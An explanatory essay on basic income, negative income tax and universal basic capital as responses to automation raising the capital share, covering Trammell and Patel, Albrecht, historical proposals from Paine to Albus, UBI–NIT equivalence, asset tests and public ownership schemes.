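# Basic income and negative income tax as a route to broad capital ownership in an automated economy

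## What basic income, negative income tax and capital ownership mean, and how automation links them

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, with no means test and no duty to work. A negative income tax (NIT), which the American economist Milton Friedman popularized in the 1960s, is an income tax that pays money to people whose income is below a set level, and pays less as their income rises. Under either scheme, the guarantee is the amount a person with no other income receives. The break-even income is the income at which a person neither gains nor loses from the payment and its tax combined. For example, under an NIT with a guarantee of $12,000 a year that shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings, someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000, and the payment reaches zero at the break-even income of $24,000.

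Both schemes pay cash, and most of the debate about them has concerned poverty. Automation also connects them to the ownership of capital. Capital means assets that produce income, such as machines, data centres, buildings, patents and the shares that represent them. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of these assets. The rest, the labour share, goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits. If machines come to do most of the work, most income may go to their owners, and few people own much capital. Everyone else would then need some claim on that income, which could be a tax-funded payment from the state, a stake in a public fund, or shares in each person's own name. Universal basic capital (UBC) is the usual name for a scheme that gives people income-producing assets of their own.

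### What an owner has

Ownership combines four rights that can be held separately. An owner receives the income from the asset, has a say in its use, as shareholders do when they vote on a company's directors, and can sell it. The law also protects her against losing it, so a government that wants her shares has to pass a law and usually has to compensate her.

Many people already have some of the rights that come with owning capital, but not others. A worker with a pension fund has a protected claim to income, but she cannot sell it before retirement, and the fund's managers vote its shares. The heir to a family trust may receive its income for life but never have the right to sell its assets. A person on a basic income has only the income, and only as long as the legislature keeps the payment in force.

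Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind and teaches at the University of Chicago, worries that governments could take cash payments away. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he pointed out that people today can earn income from their labour without any official's permission. Once labour loses its value and government cheques replace wages, people's ability to meet their basic needs depends on who wins the next election. Imas raised the same objection to the NIT, since a new government could end it when people could no longer fall back on work. Shares would give people property rights, which are harder to cancel, but he saw two drawbacks to them. Somebody has to choose which companies go into people's portfolios, and today's leading AI company may be worthless in ten years. Shares also take time to produce returns, while an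 NIT guarantees a minimum income as soon as it becomes law. Shares would also give only partial protection from political change, because a legislature could still tax the dividends.

### Why automation may raise the capital share

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Patel and Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch and at Stanford, gives the fullest recent version of the argument. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth becomes concentrated in ever fewer hands unless wars or redistribution interrupt, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

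Concentrated ownership of an asset affects incomes only if the asset earns a large share of total income. According to the essay, two private firms grow 60 to 80% of America's carrots, and this has almost no effect on inequality. In rich countries, capital has historically received 20 to 40% of income. The effect on inequality depends on whether that share rises as owners accumulate more capital.

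Where capital complements labour, falling returns tend to keep accumulation by the rich from feeding on itself, as they have for most of modern history. A carpenter has two hands and gets little use from a third hammer. As hammers multiply, each one earns less for its owner, while carpenters become scarcer relative to hammers and their wages rise. Trammell and Patel compare owners of capital to owners of oases in a desert. Each can gain by digging another well, but if they all dig, the price of water falls proportionally more than the quantity grows, and together they end up poorer.

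Capital that replaces labour, such as a robot that needs no operator, stays useful however much of it there is. Adding another robot does not make workers scarcer, so it does not raise their pay as adding another hammer does.

Economists express the difference as a single number, the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It measures how far firms shift towards capital when labour becomes dearer: if wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is 2. The effect on the two shares follows from a short calculation. Capital's income divided by labour's income is

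(r × K) / (w × L),

where K is the amount of capital, r the return on each unit of it, L the amount of labour and w the wage. When capital per worker (K/L) grows by 10%, the return relative to the wage (r/w) falls by roughly 10/σ per cent. With σ at 0.5 the fall is 20%, and capital's income shrinks by about 10% relative to labour's. With σ at 2 the fall is only 5%, and capital gains about 5% on labour. At exactly 1 the division stays where it was.

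Evidence about the past favours a low value of σ. Trammell and Patel cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, in which the finding that capital does not easily replace labour held up well for the United States. They claim that AI and robotics will eventually push σ above 1, but this has not happened across whole supply chains. In the interview with Patel, Trammell said that capital's share of the value of American computers and electronic products is still only about half when one counts everything that went into making them.

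A smaller labour share need not mean lower wages. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share if and only if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and AI is greater than 1. With the paper's standard settings, a 10% larger stock of AI raises the wage by about 0.35% but output by about 1.38%, so labour's share of output falls by about 1%. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reaches a similar result. In a competitive economy, wages peak at a certain labour share, and further automation raises average pay while the actual share is above that level. The paper estimates that it still is. Inequality grows even so, because most of the gain goes to the few people who own capital. The case for spreading capital ownership therefore does not depend on wages collapsing, and Trammell and Patel themselves allow that wages might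 be very high after full automation.

### Who owns American capital

The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in public companies they arrive at well over 0.9, working from these figures for 2023:

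| Households, by wealth | Part of household-owned public shares |
|---|---|
| Wealthiest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorer half | 1% |

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all, or owe more than they own. As of 2022, 42% held no shares.

How much people gain from automation depends on the kind of wealth they own as well as the amount. About half the wealth of the poorer half of the population is real estate, mostly their own homes, and automated factories have no use for cheap houses. The companies most likely to gain from automation are often private start-ups, which ordinary savers cannot invest in. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

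If all income came from capital and everybody owned the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. Ownership of the most productive assets is more unequal than that, so Trammell and Patel suggest a figure like 0.95, compared with the highest recorded in any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. They expect inequality to keep rising from there if the richest continue to save more and find better investments, because accumulating capital would no longer lower returns and raise wages.

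Their remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated internationally so that capital cannot escape abroad, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. In a note added in January 2026, they write that if output depended on capital alone, a flat consumption tax with its proceeds paid out in equal lump sums would discourage neither spending nor saving. These payments would in effect be a basic income. But if large investments earn better returns than small ones, capital would still end up entirely concentrated, even if the basic income kept up everyone's spending.

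Whether that is a problem depends on which parts of ownership one cares about. Trammell and Patel want to spread capital because they want to spread power. If income were the only concern, they remark, the state might as well own everything and share out the proceeds. People would then receive cash and vote in elections but make no decisions about production.

### How far the share could rise

The economist Brian Albrecht replied within weeks in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026). He finds it plausible that easier substitution of machines for people would raise the capital share, but disputes that the share would approach 100%. For that to happen, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in which a human has a comparative advantage, or capital must accumulate forever.

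Albrecht argues that endless accumulation is a hard condition to meet because savers will pay for another machine only if its earnings cover depreciation and the return they want for putting off consumption. He puts that return at 3 to 5% a year. AI hardware loses value quickly, more because newer chips are better than because old ones break, and he considers a loss of 30% a year plausible. At that rate, a new machine must earn about 33% a year to be worth building, however many machines already exist. If the return drops below that level, accumulation stops, perhaps with the capital share at 60, 70 or 80%. Rapid progress in AI encourages accumulation by making workers easier to replace, but also discourages it by making existing equipment obsolete.

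This is a sound correction to the theory, but it is less reassuring for people who own nothing. Suppose the capital share stopped rising at 70% and capital income were distributed in the same way as ownership of public shares is now. The poorer half of the population would then receive 0.7% of national income from capital, and would have to get the rest of its income from the 30% that still went to labour.

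Albrecht's other objection, that a capital tax would lower wages, is a stronger one. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will respond to the tax by saving less until the return before tax has risen enough to compensate them. Each worker then has less equipment, and wages fall. An international agreement would stop capital from moving abroad, but it would not prevent this fall in saving. Trammell and Patel concede that a capital tax would slow growth more than it does today, and they would accept slower growth. For the decades in which most people still live on wages, Albrecht has the stronger argument about taxes on ordinary new investment. His objection is much weaker against taxes on land, because taxing land does not reduce its supply. It also does not determine how the state uses the revenue. Trammell said in the interview that how a government raises revenue and what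 it hands out are separate choices, so it could tax broadly and buy shares for everyone.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputed the premises behind the forecast of runaway inequality. He agreed that the forecast follows, but only if humans still own the capital, the law still respects property on any scale, and some government can still collect taxes. He saw no reason to expect any of these in a world where AI systems outperform people at everything. If he is right, owning shares would protect people less than its supporters hope, and state payments would be no safer.

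### Work that only people can do

Another reply is that some work will stay human because customers want a human to do it. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls this the relational sector, where the person is part of what the customer is buying. As machines make other things cheap, people have money left over, and Imas expects them to spend a growing share of it on things that machines cannot make plentiful. The same forces once moved 40% of the American workforce off farms. The relational sector could include doctors as well as performers such as ballerinas. Software might take over a doctor's paperwork and phone calls, while the doctor still delivers the diagnosis and supports the patient.

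In an experiment, Imas and his colleagues asked people to bid real money for an art print, telling some that a person had made it and others that an AI had. When the print was the only one of its kind, people bid much more for the human-made one. When they were told there were 500 copies, bids for the human-made print fell sharply, while bids for the AI-made print did not change. Imas infers that buyers were paying for a connection with a particular artist. The experiment covered only one product, and he admits that nobody has measured how much people would pay to keep a human in most other jobs.

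Trammell doubts that work such as singing can hold up the labour share. He imagines a Mongolian of the distant past forecasting a rich, mechanised future. If the forecaster assumed that no new goods would appear, he would conclude that people would soon have all the horses, yoghurt and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects machines to keep adding new goods in the same way, though he grants that it could go either way. He is more hopeful about wages. He writes in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that in the most straightforward models wages rise even when machines can do everything, because people keep a comparative advantage in something and can trade on it, but he does not rule out wages falling to zero.

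New jobs can arise even if customers have no preference for human company. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy in which automation creates new tasks for workers as it removes old ones. The labour share of income settles at about 40% with no new tasks and about 60% with enough of them to offset automation. Nobody yet knows how many new tasks to expect.

The American labour share was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, although real hourly pay had risen by 1.0% over the year (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The share had stayed around 63% through the late twentieth century. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) finds that the fall since the pandemic resembles earlier ones and took place within industries. AI is probably not yet the main cause. Gregory Daco, chief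 economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the decline largely predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, 2026).

### Earlier proposals, from Paine to Albus

The idea of paying everyone out of property is much older than computers. Thomas Paine, the English-born pamphleteer of the American Revolution, proposed it in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He argued that the earth in its natural state belonged to everyone and that landowners could rightly own only the improvements made to it, so they owed the community rent for the ground itself. He wanted to collect this rent through a tax of about a tenth on inheritances and pay every person, rich or poor, £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50, as a right. The yearly payment was an income, while the payment at 21 was meant as capital, with which a couple starting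 out could buy a cow and the tools to work a few acres.

The British economist James Meade brought automation into the argument in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). He observed that wages both steer labour to where it is most useful and give most people their living. If automation lowered the wage at which employers would hire everyone who wanted work, wages could no longer serve both purposes well. Meade foresaw that if only a few people owned property, they would become enormously rich and a mass of people would work as their servants.

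Meade considered four alternatives. In a trade union state, unions or the law would hold wages up, which would leave some people without work. A welfare state would tax the rich to top up the incomes of the poor, but Meade feared that the high tax rates this needed would weaken the incentive to work and invest. In a property-owning democracy, the state would break up large fortunes and help people of small means build up property, until most citizens lived partly on wages and partly on the return from what they owned. In a socialist state, the government would own much of the capital itself and could pay the profits out to citizens. Meade favoured a mixture of the last two, because wages could then fall to whatever level keeps people employed without making anyone poor. He also valued property because it gives people security and bargaining power that a top-up from the tax office does not.

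The American lawyer Louis Kelso argued for spreading capital ownership instead of guaranteeing income. In *The Capitalist Manifesto* (1958), written with the philosopher Mortimer Adler, he claimed that machines already produced most of the growing output, so households should earn more of their living from owning capital. He argued that a guaranteed income would leave ownership unchanged and make everyone without capital depend on redistribution. Kelso thought most people couldn't buy capital because only those with savings could get the credit to do so. He proposed that workers buy shares with borrowed money and repay the loan from the shares' earnings, after which they would own the shares outright. This became the employee stock ownership plan, which thousands of American companies now use. The plan works only if the shares earn more than the loan costs, and it doesn't help people who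 have no employer.

James Albus, an engineer who worked on robots at the US National Bureau of Standards, tried to include them. In *Peoples' Capitalism* (1976) he proposed a National Mutual Fund that would borrow from the Federal Reserve, invest the money in automated industry and pay the profits to every adult citizen as a dividend. Central-bank credit would thus let the public acquire capital without having savings first, whereas the bills and company proposals of 2026 rely mainly on the AI companies. Because so much new money might drive up prices before the new factories had produced anything, Albus also proposed compulsory saving, which would hold back part of people's income when inflation threatened and return it later with interest.

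## Choosing between a universal grant and a negative income tax

Albus wanted every adult to receive the same dividend, whereas a negative income tax (NIT) pays only people below the break-even income. If the tax rates match, the two schemes leave every person with the same income, even though the NIT looks much cheaper. The choice between them is mainly about administration, the taxes that pay for the scheme, and the treatment of people who own a little capital.

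### The two formulas

Let y be a person's income from all other sources, G the guarantee and t the tax rate. Under a UBI with a flat tax, everyone receives G and pays tax on every dollar of other income, so net income is

G + (1 − t)y.

Under an NIT, a person's tax is

t(y − y*),

where y* is the break-even income. Below y* the tax is negative, and the tax office pays the person that amount. Net income is therefore y − t(y − y*), which rearranges to ty* + (1 − t)y. A person with no income ends up with ty*, so G = t·y*, and putting G into the NIT formula turns it into the UBI formula.

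A designer can choose any two of the guarantee, the rate and the break-even income, and the third follows. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a rate of 40%, the break-even income is $30,000. Four people would then fare as follows:

| Other income | UBI payment | Tax under UBI | NIT payment | Tax under NIT | Net income under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
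| $15,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $21,000 |
| $30,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $0 | $30,000 |
| $90,000 | $12,000 | $36,000 | $0 | $24,000 | $66,000 |
| Total | $48,000 | $54,000 | $18,000 | $24,000 | $129,000 |

The treasury pays out $48,000 under the UBI and only $18,000 under the NIT, but it collects $30,000 more in tax under the UBI. Either way, it has $6,000 left for other purposes. All four people keep 60 cents of any extra dollar under both plans, so their incentives are the same under each.

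Friedman accepted this. When the Brazilian senator Eduardo Suplicy asked him in 2000 to compare the two schemes, he replied that a basic income was "simply another way to introduce a negative income tax", provided that the income tax had no exemption. US BIG Network's *News on the Basic Income Guarantee, June 2000* (2000) includes his answers. The Harvard economist Greg Mankiw has offered audiences a choice between two plans. One pays $1,000 a month to people with no income, withdraws 20 cents for each dollar they earn, and taxes income above $60,000 at 20%. The other pays everyone $1,000 a month and taxes all income at 20%. York's *Illustrating How a UBI and Means-Tested Transfers Can Be Equivalent* sets out both plans in tables. In *How to Increase Taxes on the Rich* (2020), Mankiw calls the difference "only a matter of framing".

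### Gross cost and net cost

Chang, Han and Kim (2024), in *Negative income tax and universal basic income in the eyes of Aiyagari*, prove that a UBI and an NIT can be equivalent in an economy where income comes from capital as well as from work. If the government spends exactly what it collects, the break-even income equals average income. In their model of the United States, a UBI of 20% of average income costs 15.4% of GDP, while an NIT with identical results costs 3.8%. The difference, 11.6% of GDP, is money that people pay in tax and get back as a grant.

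In *Negative Income Tax is Not Cheaper Than Universal Basic Income*, Scott Santens, an American campaigner for basic income, compares a person who receives $600 a month from an NIT with one who receives $1,200 from a UBI and pays $600 of it back in tax. Each person costs the state $600 a month. He is right that the net cost is the same, although a government proposing a UBI would still have to announce a larger budget and higher taxes.

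He is less convincing when he argues that an NIT puts the burden on the middle class and spares the rich. His example is an American child tax credit that shrank by 5% of income for married couples with incomes between $150,000 and $400,000. He estimates that a surtax of less than 1% on everyone above $150,000 could have raised the same money. That is a good argument for a broader tax, but an NIT can also have a gentle phase-out and a high top rate. Likewise, a UBI with two tax bands could exactly copy the NIT that does best in the model of Chang and colleagues. That NIT pays 19.5% of average income to people with no income, withdraws about a quarter of each dollar they then receive, and taxes higher incomes at 8%.

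### Paying before or after income is known

The agency that pays a UBI does not need to know anyone's income, because the tax office adjusts for income later. The amount due under an NIT is certain only at the end of the year, and poor families need the money sooner.

*Is a Negative Income Tax Practical?* (Tobin, Pechman and Mieszkowski, 1967) describes two ways around this. In the first, the government posts every family its full guarantee in twice-monthly instalments, and employers withhold the phase-out from wages. A couple with a guarantee of $1,600 a year would get 24 cheques of $66.67, and their employers would withhold half of the first $322 they earned each month. Families who expected to gain nothing could opt out of both the cheques and the withholding. In the second, families state their expected income on a postcard, receive only the net amount, and settle up when they file their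 tax return.

Under the automatic method, an NIT looks like a UBI to recipients. Tobin and colleagues found it hard to choose between this method and income declarations. Declarations avoid much needless payment and repayment, but they give people a reason to understate their income and require paperwork from those who need the money. Automatic payment shifts the paperwork to people who don't want the money, who are probably better at filling in forms.

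Payments based on out-of-date information can miss people in need. Santens, in *The Universality Argument for Basic Income*, recalls that the American government based its 2020 pandemic cheques on the latest tax return it held, which for millions of people was from 2018. Some people who had earned too much in 2018 to qualify were in need by 2020 but got nothing, whereas a UBI would already have reached them.

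The two schemes are no longer equivalent for people with irregular income if the phase-out rate differs from the ordinary tax rate. Under the more generous plan of Tobin and his colleagues, a family of four had a guarantee of $2,600, a phase-out rate of 50% and a break-even income of $5,200. If it earned $10,000 spread evenly over three years, it would receive a total of $2,800. If it earned the $10,000 in one year and nothing in the other two, it would come out $4,086 ahead over the three years. With a single flat rate, the timing would make no difference. This matters for people with capital, who may report a large gain in the year they sell shares and little income in the next.

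### Individuals and households

A UBI normally goes to each person separately. NIT proposals usually add up a household's income and set one guarantee for the whole household, because two people can live together more cheaply than apart.

Household rules can give families a reason to split up. Tobin and colleagues gave the first two adults $800 each, so that a couple had no reason to pose as two single people, but they gave less for each further child and nothing after the sixth. A family of twelve would get $3,800 if it stayed together and $6,200 if it split in two. They thought defining the family might be the hardest legal and administrative problem, because some children lived with grandmothers, some fathers supported children elsewhere, and some students were neither dependent nor independent.

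Whether a scheme assesses individuals or households affects who receives the money, but not a couple's total income, if the guarantee is the same for each adult and the tax is flat. Suppose one partner earns $60,000 and the other nothing, under the $12,000 guarantee and 40% rate. A household NIT pays them nothing, because their joint income is at the break-even point for two adults. A UBI pays $12,000 to the partner without earnings, while the earner's tax exceeds her own grant by the same amount. Treating each adult separately is the natural choice for a scheme meant to lead to ownership, because shares need a named owner.

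### Who claims, and how it feels

People often fail to claim benefits they are entitled to. The American program most similar to an NIT is the earned income tax credit (EITC), which tops up low wages through the tax return. According to Santens, one in five eligible people do not receive it, the tax office miscalculates about one payment in four, and tax preparers' fees take an average of 11% of the benefit. By comparison, running costs for Social Security, the American state pension, are about 0.5%.

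Santens also cites New Mexico, which made child care free for all families in November 2025. Four in five families had already qualified under the old income limit, and he reports that 54% of the newly enrolled families came from this group. Some may not have known they qualified, and others may have been ashamed to ask. In food stamp research he cites, 45% of eligible people who did not enroll gave stigma as a reason.

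These figures come from an advocate, and they count against particular programmes more than against the NIT formula. The EITC requires a tax return and pays only people who work. The New Mexico reform was also in the news, and the publicity alone would have brought in some families. An NIT would avoid most of these failures if the government sent the guarantee to everyone, as Tobin and his colleagues suggested. A UBI would also miss people for whom the agency has no address or bank account.

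People may also react differently to the two schemes even when both leave them with the same income. Santens describes an experiment at the University of Essex in which people did a paid task and owed tax on it. Some paid the tax out of a benefit they had received at the start, and others paid it out of their earnings. The first group were about three times as likely to stop early, although the sums were the same. In *Negative Income Tax (NIT) and Unconditional Basic Income (UBI)*, Santens gives the example of someone on a salary of $36,000, who has $3,100 a month under either scheme. Under the NIT that is $3,000 in pay and a $100 top-up, and under the UBI it is $2,100 in pay and a $1,000 grant. It is not obvious which would feel worse, since the UBI leaves the benefit alone but takes $900 from each month's pay.

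### What happens to a poor person who saves

At the 40% rate, a cleaner who earns $15,000 and receives $500 a year in dividends from her shares keeps $300 of the dividends under either scheme. The NIT reduces her payment by $200, while the UBI leaves her payment unchanged but adds $200 to her tax. A millionaire also keeps 60% of his dividends, so neither formula leaves the small saver with a smaller share than the large one.

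Actual proposals often do, because they withdraw the payment faster than they tax ordinary incomes. Under the 1967 plan, a poor family would have kept 50 cents of each dollar of dividends, while a family with an income just too high for the NIT would have kept about 83 cents. Tobin and colleagues also wanted to count income that the ordinary tax left out, including the whole of any capital gain and an assumed 5% return on the family's home. They considered this fairer because a person living off shares and a person who has sold his shares to buy a house may be equally well off, though only the first has dividends to report.

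A UBI can avoid taxing the cleaner's dividends if something other than an income tax funds it. Santens suggests a tax on land or consumption. With a 10% consumption tax and a grant of $15,000, anyone who spends less than $150,000 a year gains, and dividends that people reinvest go untaxed. An NIT cannot leave dividends untaxed in this way, because the payment shrinks as income rises, whatever other taxes help to fund it.

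Both schemes may weaken the motive to save, since people with a guaranteed income have less need of a reserve. In the model of Chang and colleagues, a payment of 20% of average income eventually reduces the capital stock by 22% under either scheme. At an 8% tax rate, capital falls by about 9% under a UBI and by about 12% under the NIT with the steeper phase-out. These declines are relative to an economy with no taxes or transfers, so they overstate the effect in a country that already has both. The model also does not cover a state that uses some of the revenue to buy capital.

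Asset tests do the most harm to a poor saver. An asset test denies or reduces a payment because of what someone owns, regardless of the income it brings. Neither a universal grant nor a negative income tax has one in its formula, but governments often add them to benefits for the poor. Tobin and colleagues recognized that a scheme might be discredited if people with substantial wealth but little income could draw public money. In their day, a person with $100,000 of IBM stock received less than $1,000 a year in dividends. But they disliked a fixed limit of, say, $25,000, because a family could lose its whole payment by going slightly over it and would have reason to hide or give away its savings.

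They proposed instead to reduce the payment each year by 10% of a family's net worth above an exemption, which they set at four to eight times the guarantee. A family with a guarantee of $3,000, an exemption of $24,000 and a net worth of $50,000 would lose $2,600 a year. This is gentler than a fixed limit, but it still penalises ownership severely. Suppose the family holds $1,000 of shares above the exemption, which earn 5%, or $50 a year. The 50% phase-out takes $25 of that, and the asset rule takes another $100. The family is $75 a year worse off for owning the shares, and would do better to spend the money. They could reply that few poor families had that much, since only 39% of those with incomes below $3,000 had a net worth above $5,000, but a programme to spread capital would aim to increase poor families' wealth.

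### Evidence on asset tests and saving

After the American welfare reform of 1996, states could raise or drop the asset limits on cash assistance for poor families, and economists expected those families to save more as a result. *Do Welfare Asset Limits Affect Household Saving?* (Hurst and Ziliak, 2004) compared single mothers with male heads of household and women without children from 1994 to 2001, and found no effect on saving. *Welfare Reform and Household Saving* (Hurst and Ziliak, 2001) had found a modest rise in bank balances and similar savings among the households most likely to need welfare, but none in wider measures of wealth. However, *Welfare Reform and Asset Accumulation*, which used the same national household survey, found that families were more likely to have financial assets and bank accounts where their state had raised the limit earlier.

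These studies suggest that removing an asset test does little by itself to get poor people to save, probably because most have little left to save. They provide little evidence about shares that the state gives away. A recipient of such shares would own assets from the first day, and the test could push her to sell them. Dropping the test may also save money. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Do Limits on Family Assets Affect Participation in, Costs of TANF?* (2016) found that administrative spending was about 2% lower in states with moderate limits and an exemption for at least one vehicle than in states with low limits.

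### Relief for the poor or a dividend for everyone

*Capitalism and Freedom* (Friedman, 1962) proposed the NIT to relieve poverty. The American income tax then exempted the first $600 of each person's income. Friedman wanted the government to pay anyone with less than that half the shortfall, so a person with no income would get $300. He argued that the money would go to people because they were poor, not because they were farmers or old. They would get it in cash, taxpayers could see the cost, and the scheme would not interfere with prices or wages as farm supports and minimum wages did. It would weaken the incentive to work, but an extra dollar earned would always leave a person with more to spend.

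He also thought it would cost far less than the programmes it replaced. In 1961, governments in the United States spent about $33 billion on welfare, counting pensions and farm supports. That would have paid nearly $6,000 to every household in the poorest tenth. Raising the poorest fifth to the income of the household just above them would have cost less than half of the $33 billion. The saving depends on abolishing the existing programmes, including pensions that people had paid for and planned their lives around. President Nixon later tried to enact a version of the idea, and experiments in several American cities tested it.

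Santens argues in *Universal Basic Income Is Your Productivity Dividend* that most of today's output rests on knowledge inherited from earlier generations, and that companies trained their AI systems on text, sound and images that billions of people made. Public money also paid for much of the early research. Since nobody can work out how much each person contributed, he thinks everyone should have an equal share. A company pays the same dividend on each share whether its holder is rich or poor, and in his view only an equal payment sends every person the message "you are a shareholder". An NIT can produce the same incomes, but it treats the money as help for people whose incomes are too low.

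This goes too far as a claim about ownership. A recipient of a UBI has the income but none of an owner's other rights, so she is no more an owner than someone on an NIT. The equal payment does fit better with a public fund, though, because the fund can simply divide its yearly income equally among citizens. The cost of an NIT depends on how far people's incomes fall below the break-even level, so it rises in a slump, when the fund's companies are likely to be earning least. The government would have to cover the gap with taxes or borrowing.

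### When few people have earnings

Friedman imagined a majority willingly taxing itself to help an unfortunate minority. His main worry was that a majority might instead vote itself money at the expense of an unwilling minority. The only safeguard he could suggest was the restraint and good will of voters. If machines did most of the work, recipients would be the majority from the start.

In that economy the two schemes would also look much the same. The NIT has a smaller budget today because many people have income that reduces or eliminates their payments. Imagine a town of 100 people in which five own all the machines and receive $600,000 each, and the other 95 have no income. With a 40% tax and a $12,000 guarantee, a UBI pays out $1.2 million and an NIT pays out $1.14 million. The difference is the five grants to the owners. The NIT's payments are 95% of the UBI's here, compared with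 less than two-fifths in the four-person example.

Most of the administrative differences shrink as well. Nearly everyone receives the full guarantee, so the tax office has few changing incomes to track and recipients face little stigma. Santens argues that an NIT becomes less suitable as capital replaces labour, because it always involves a tax on income. But the phase-out affects only people with some income below the break-even level, and this town has none. How to tax the five owners is a separate choice, and either scheme could use land or consumption taxes instead of an income tax.

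The schemes would differ again if ownership spread. If each of the 95 people received shares that paid $5,000 a year, the NIT would cut each person's payment by $2,000, while a UBI funded by taxes on land or consumption would reduce neither the grant nor the dividends. If the hundred people owned the machines equally, each would have an income of $30,000. The NIT would then pay nobody, and a UBI funded by the 40% income tax would pay each person $12,000 and collect the same amount from them in tax.

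## Deciding what claim on capital people get

The town with five owners could share out the $3 million a year that the machines earn in three ways. It could tax the owners at 40% and pay everyone cash. It could transfer 40% of the machines to a public fund, which would pay everyone a dividend. Or it could give everyone equal shares of that 40% in their own names. In each case, a person without machines would end up with $12,000 a year and each of the five owners with $372,000. The claims differ in who controls the machines and in what a later government would have to do to stop the payments.

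| Claim | Who votes the shares | Who can sell them | How a government could take the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from a capital tax | Private owners | Private owners | Cut the payment |
| Dividend from a public fund | The fund | The fund | Spend the fund's income or assets on something else |
| Personal shares | Each citizen | Each citizen, if the rules allow it | Tax the dividends or seize the shares |

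### How much control each claim gives

Trammell and Ho's *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026) ranks schemes for sharing income by how much control they give people over capital. It uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI and robots that could take over most human work.

Philanthropy gives people no control. It could last only if robot owners valued one another's cooperation and withheld it from any owner who stopped giving, and a falling-out among them could end it. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on it. A UBI gives people a little control, because they can vote for politicians, who can tax and regulate companies that do business in the country. A sovereign wealth fund, through which a state owns shares and other assets, also gives the state a shareholder's votes. The fund collects dividends even from companies that operate abroad or move there. With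 UBC, people cast the votes and collect the dividends themselves.

At the far end of the ranking, each citizen would own some valuable equipment fitted with a switch that let her direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. Workers can stop production today by going on strike, but they will lose that power once robots do all the work. People with switches could stop some of the machines instead, giving up income as strikers give up wages. Trammell and Ho admit that building such devices into critical infrastructure could be immensely risky, and they use the idea mainly to show what full control would involve. The switches would also need protection from hackers and from other owners who wanted to disable them.

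The ranking can change with the details of a scheme. Suppose 100 million small shareholders together hold 40% of a company's votes. None of them can change a result alone, so few have any reason to study the company's plans. A public fund with the same 40% could often decide the vote, and if voters controlled the fund, they might have more influence over the company than the small shareholders would. Shares without votes give people no more say in a company than a cash payment does.

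### Giving cash and letting people buy shares

People who want capital could buy it with a basic income. Trammell and Ho compare the choice between giving people capital and giving them income to the old argument over whether to give poor people food stamps or money. With an income, one person could buy bonds, another could buy voting shares, and a third could buy a family farm and run it herself. Someone who trusted the government to keep paying could choose not to buy any capital.

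Trammell and Ho also give reasons for handing out capital directly. People might save too little or invest badly, partly because they are used to being able to live off their work. The state may also be able to invest more cheaply than individuals. A fund is large enough to buy into private companies that ordinary savers cannot invest in, and it could vote on behalf of millions of people who would struggle to coordinate their votes.

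Their remaining reason is the most important one, because it applies even to people who save sensibly. If a few people control most of the capital, and that capital includes factories that can make armed drones, they may be able to dominate everyone else. Widespread ownership would make this harder, but each buyer gets only a tiny part of that benefit. Voting shares tend to cost slightly more than non-voting ones. A careful saver would buy the cheaper kind, since her few votes would change nothing. If all savers did this, the votes would stay with the people who already had them. Cash alone is therefore unlikely to spread control, even if it spreads wealth.

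### When a tax makes the state a part-owner

A tax can bring the state the same money as a shareholding, as the economist E. Cary Brown showed in 1948. *Government as Investor* (Morrow, 2017) explains Brown's argument and its consequences for the government.

Brown's result requires a cash-flow tax, under which a company deducts the full cost of an investment in the year it invests and later pays tax on everything the investment brings in. Suppose the rate is 30% and a company spends $100 on a machine. The deduction reduces its tax bill by $30. If it owes no tax, the state sends it $30. Either way, the company has put in $70 and the state $30. The state then takes 30% of the proceeds, as a partner with a 30% stake would. The table shows what happens if the machine produces all its proceeds a year later. The last column gives the owner's return under a 30% tax on profits with no relief for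 losses.

| Proceeds | State receives | Owner keeps | Return to both | Owner's return under the profits tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $45 | $105 | +50% | +35% |
| $110 | $33 | $77 | +10% | +7% |
| $40 | $12 | $28 | −60% | −60% |
| $0 | $0 | $0 | −100% | −100% |

The cash-flow tax does not change the owner's percentage return. The profits tax reduces her gains but not her losses, which makes risky investments less attractive.

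However, the state has to pay for its stake. Suppose investors need a return of at least 10% a year to invest, which economists call the normal return. If the machine brings in $110, the state's $33 is only its own $30 plus the normal return, which it could have earned by investing elsewhere. If the machine brings in $150, the state receives $45, or $12 more. That $12 is 30% of the machine's $40 of rent, which is what economists call earnings above the normal return. A patent or a dominant position in a market can produce rents. A cash-flow tax can therefore pay for a large basic income only if rents are large or the state has put in a great deal of money over the years.

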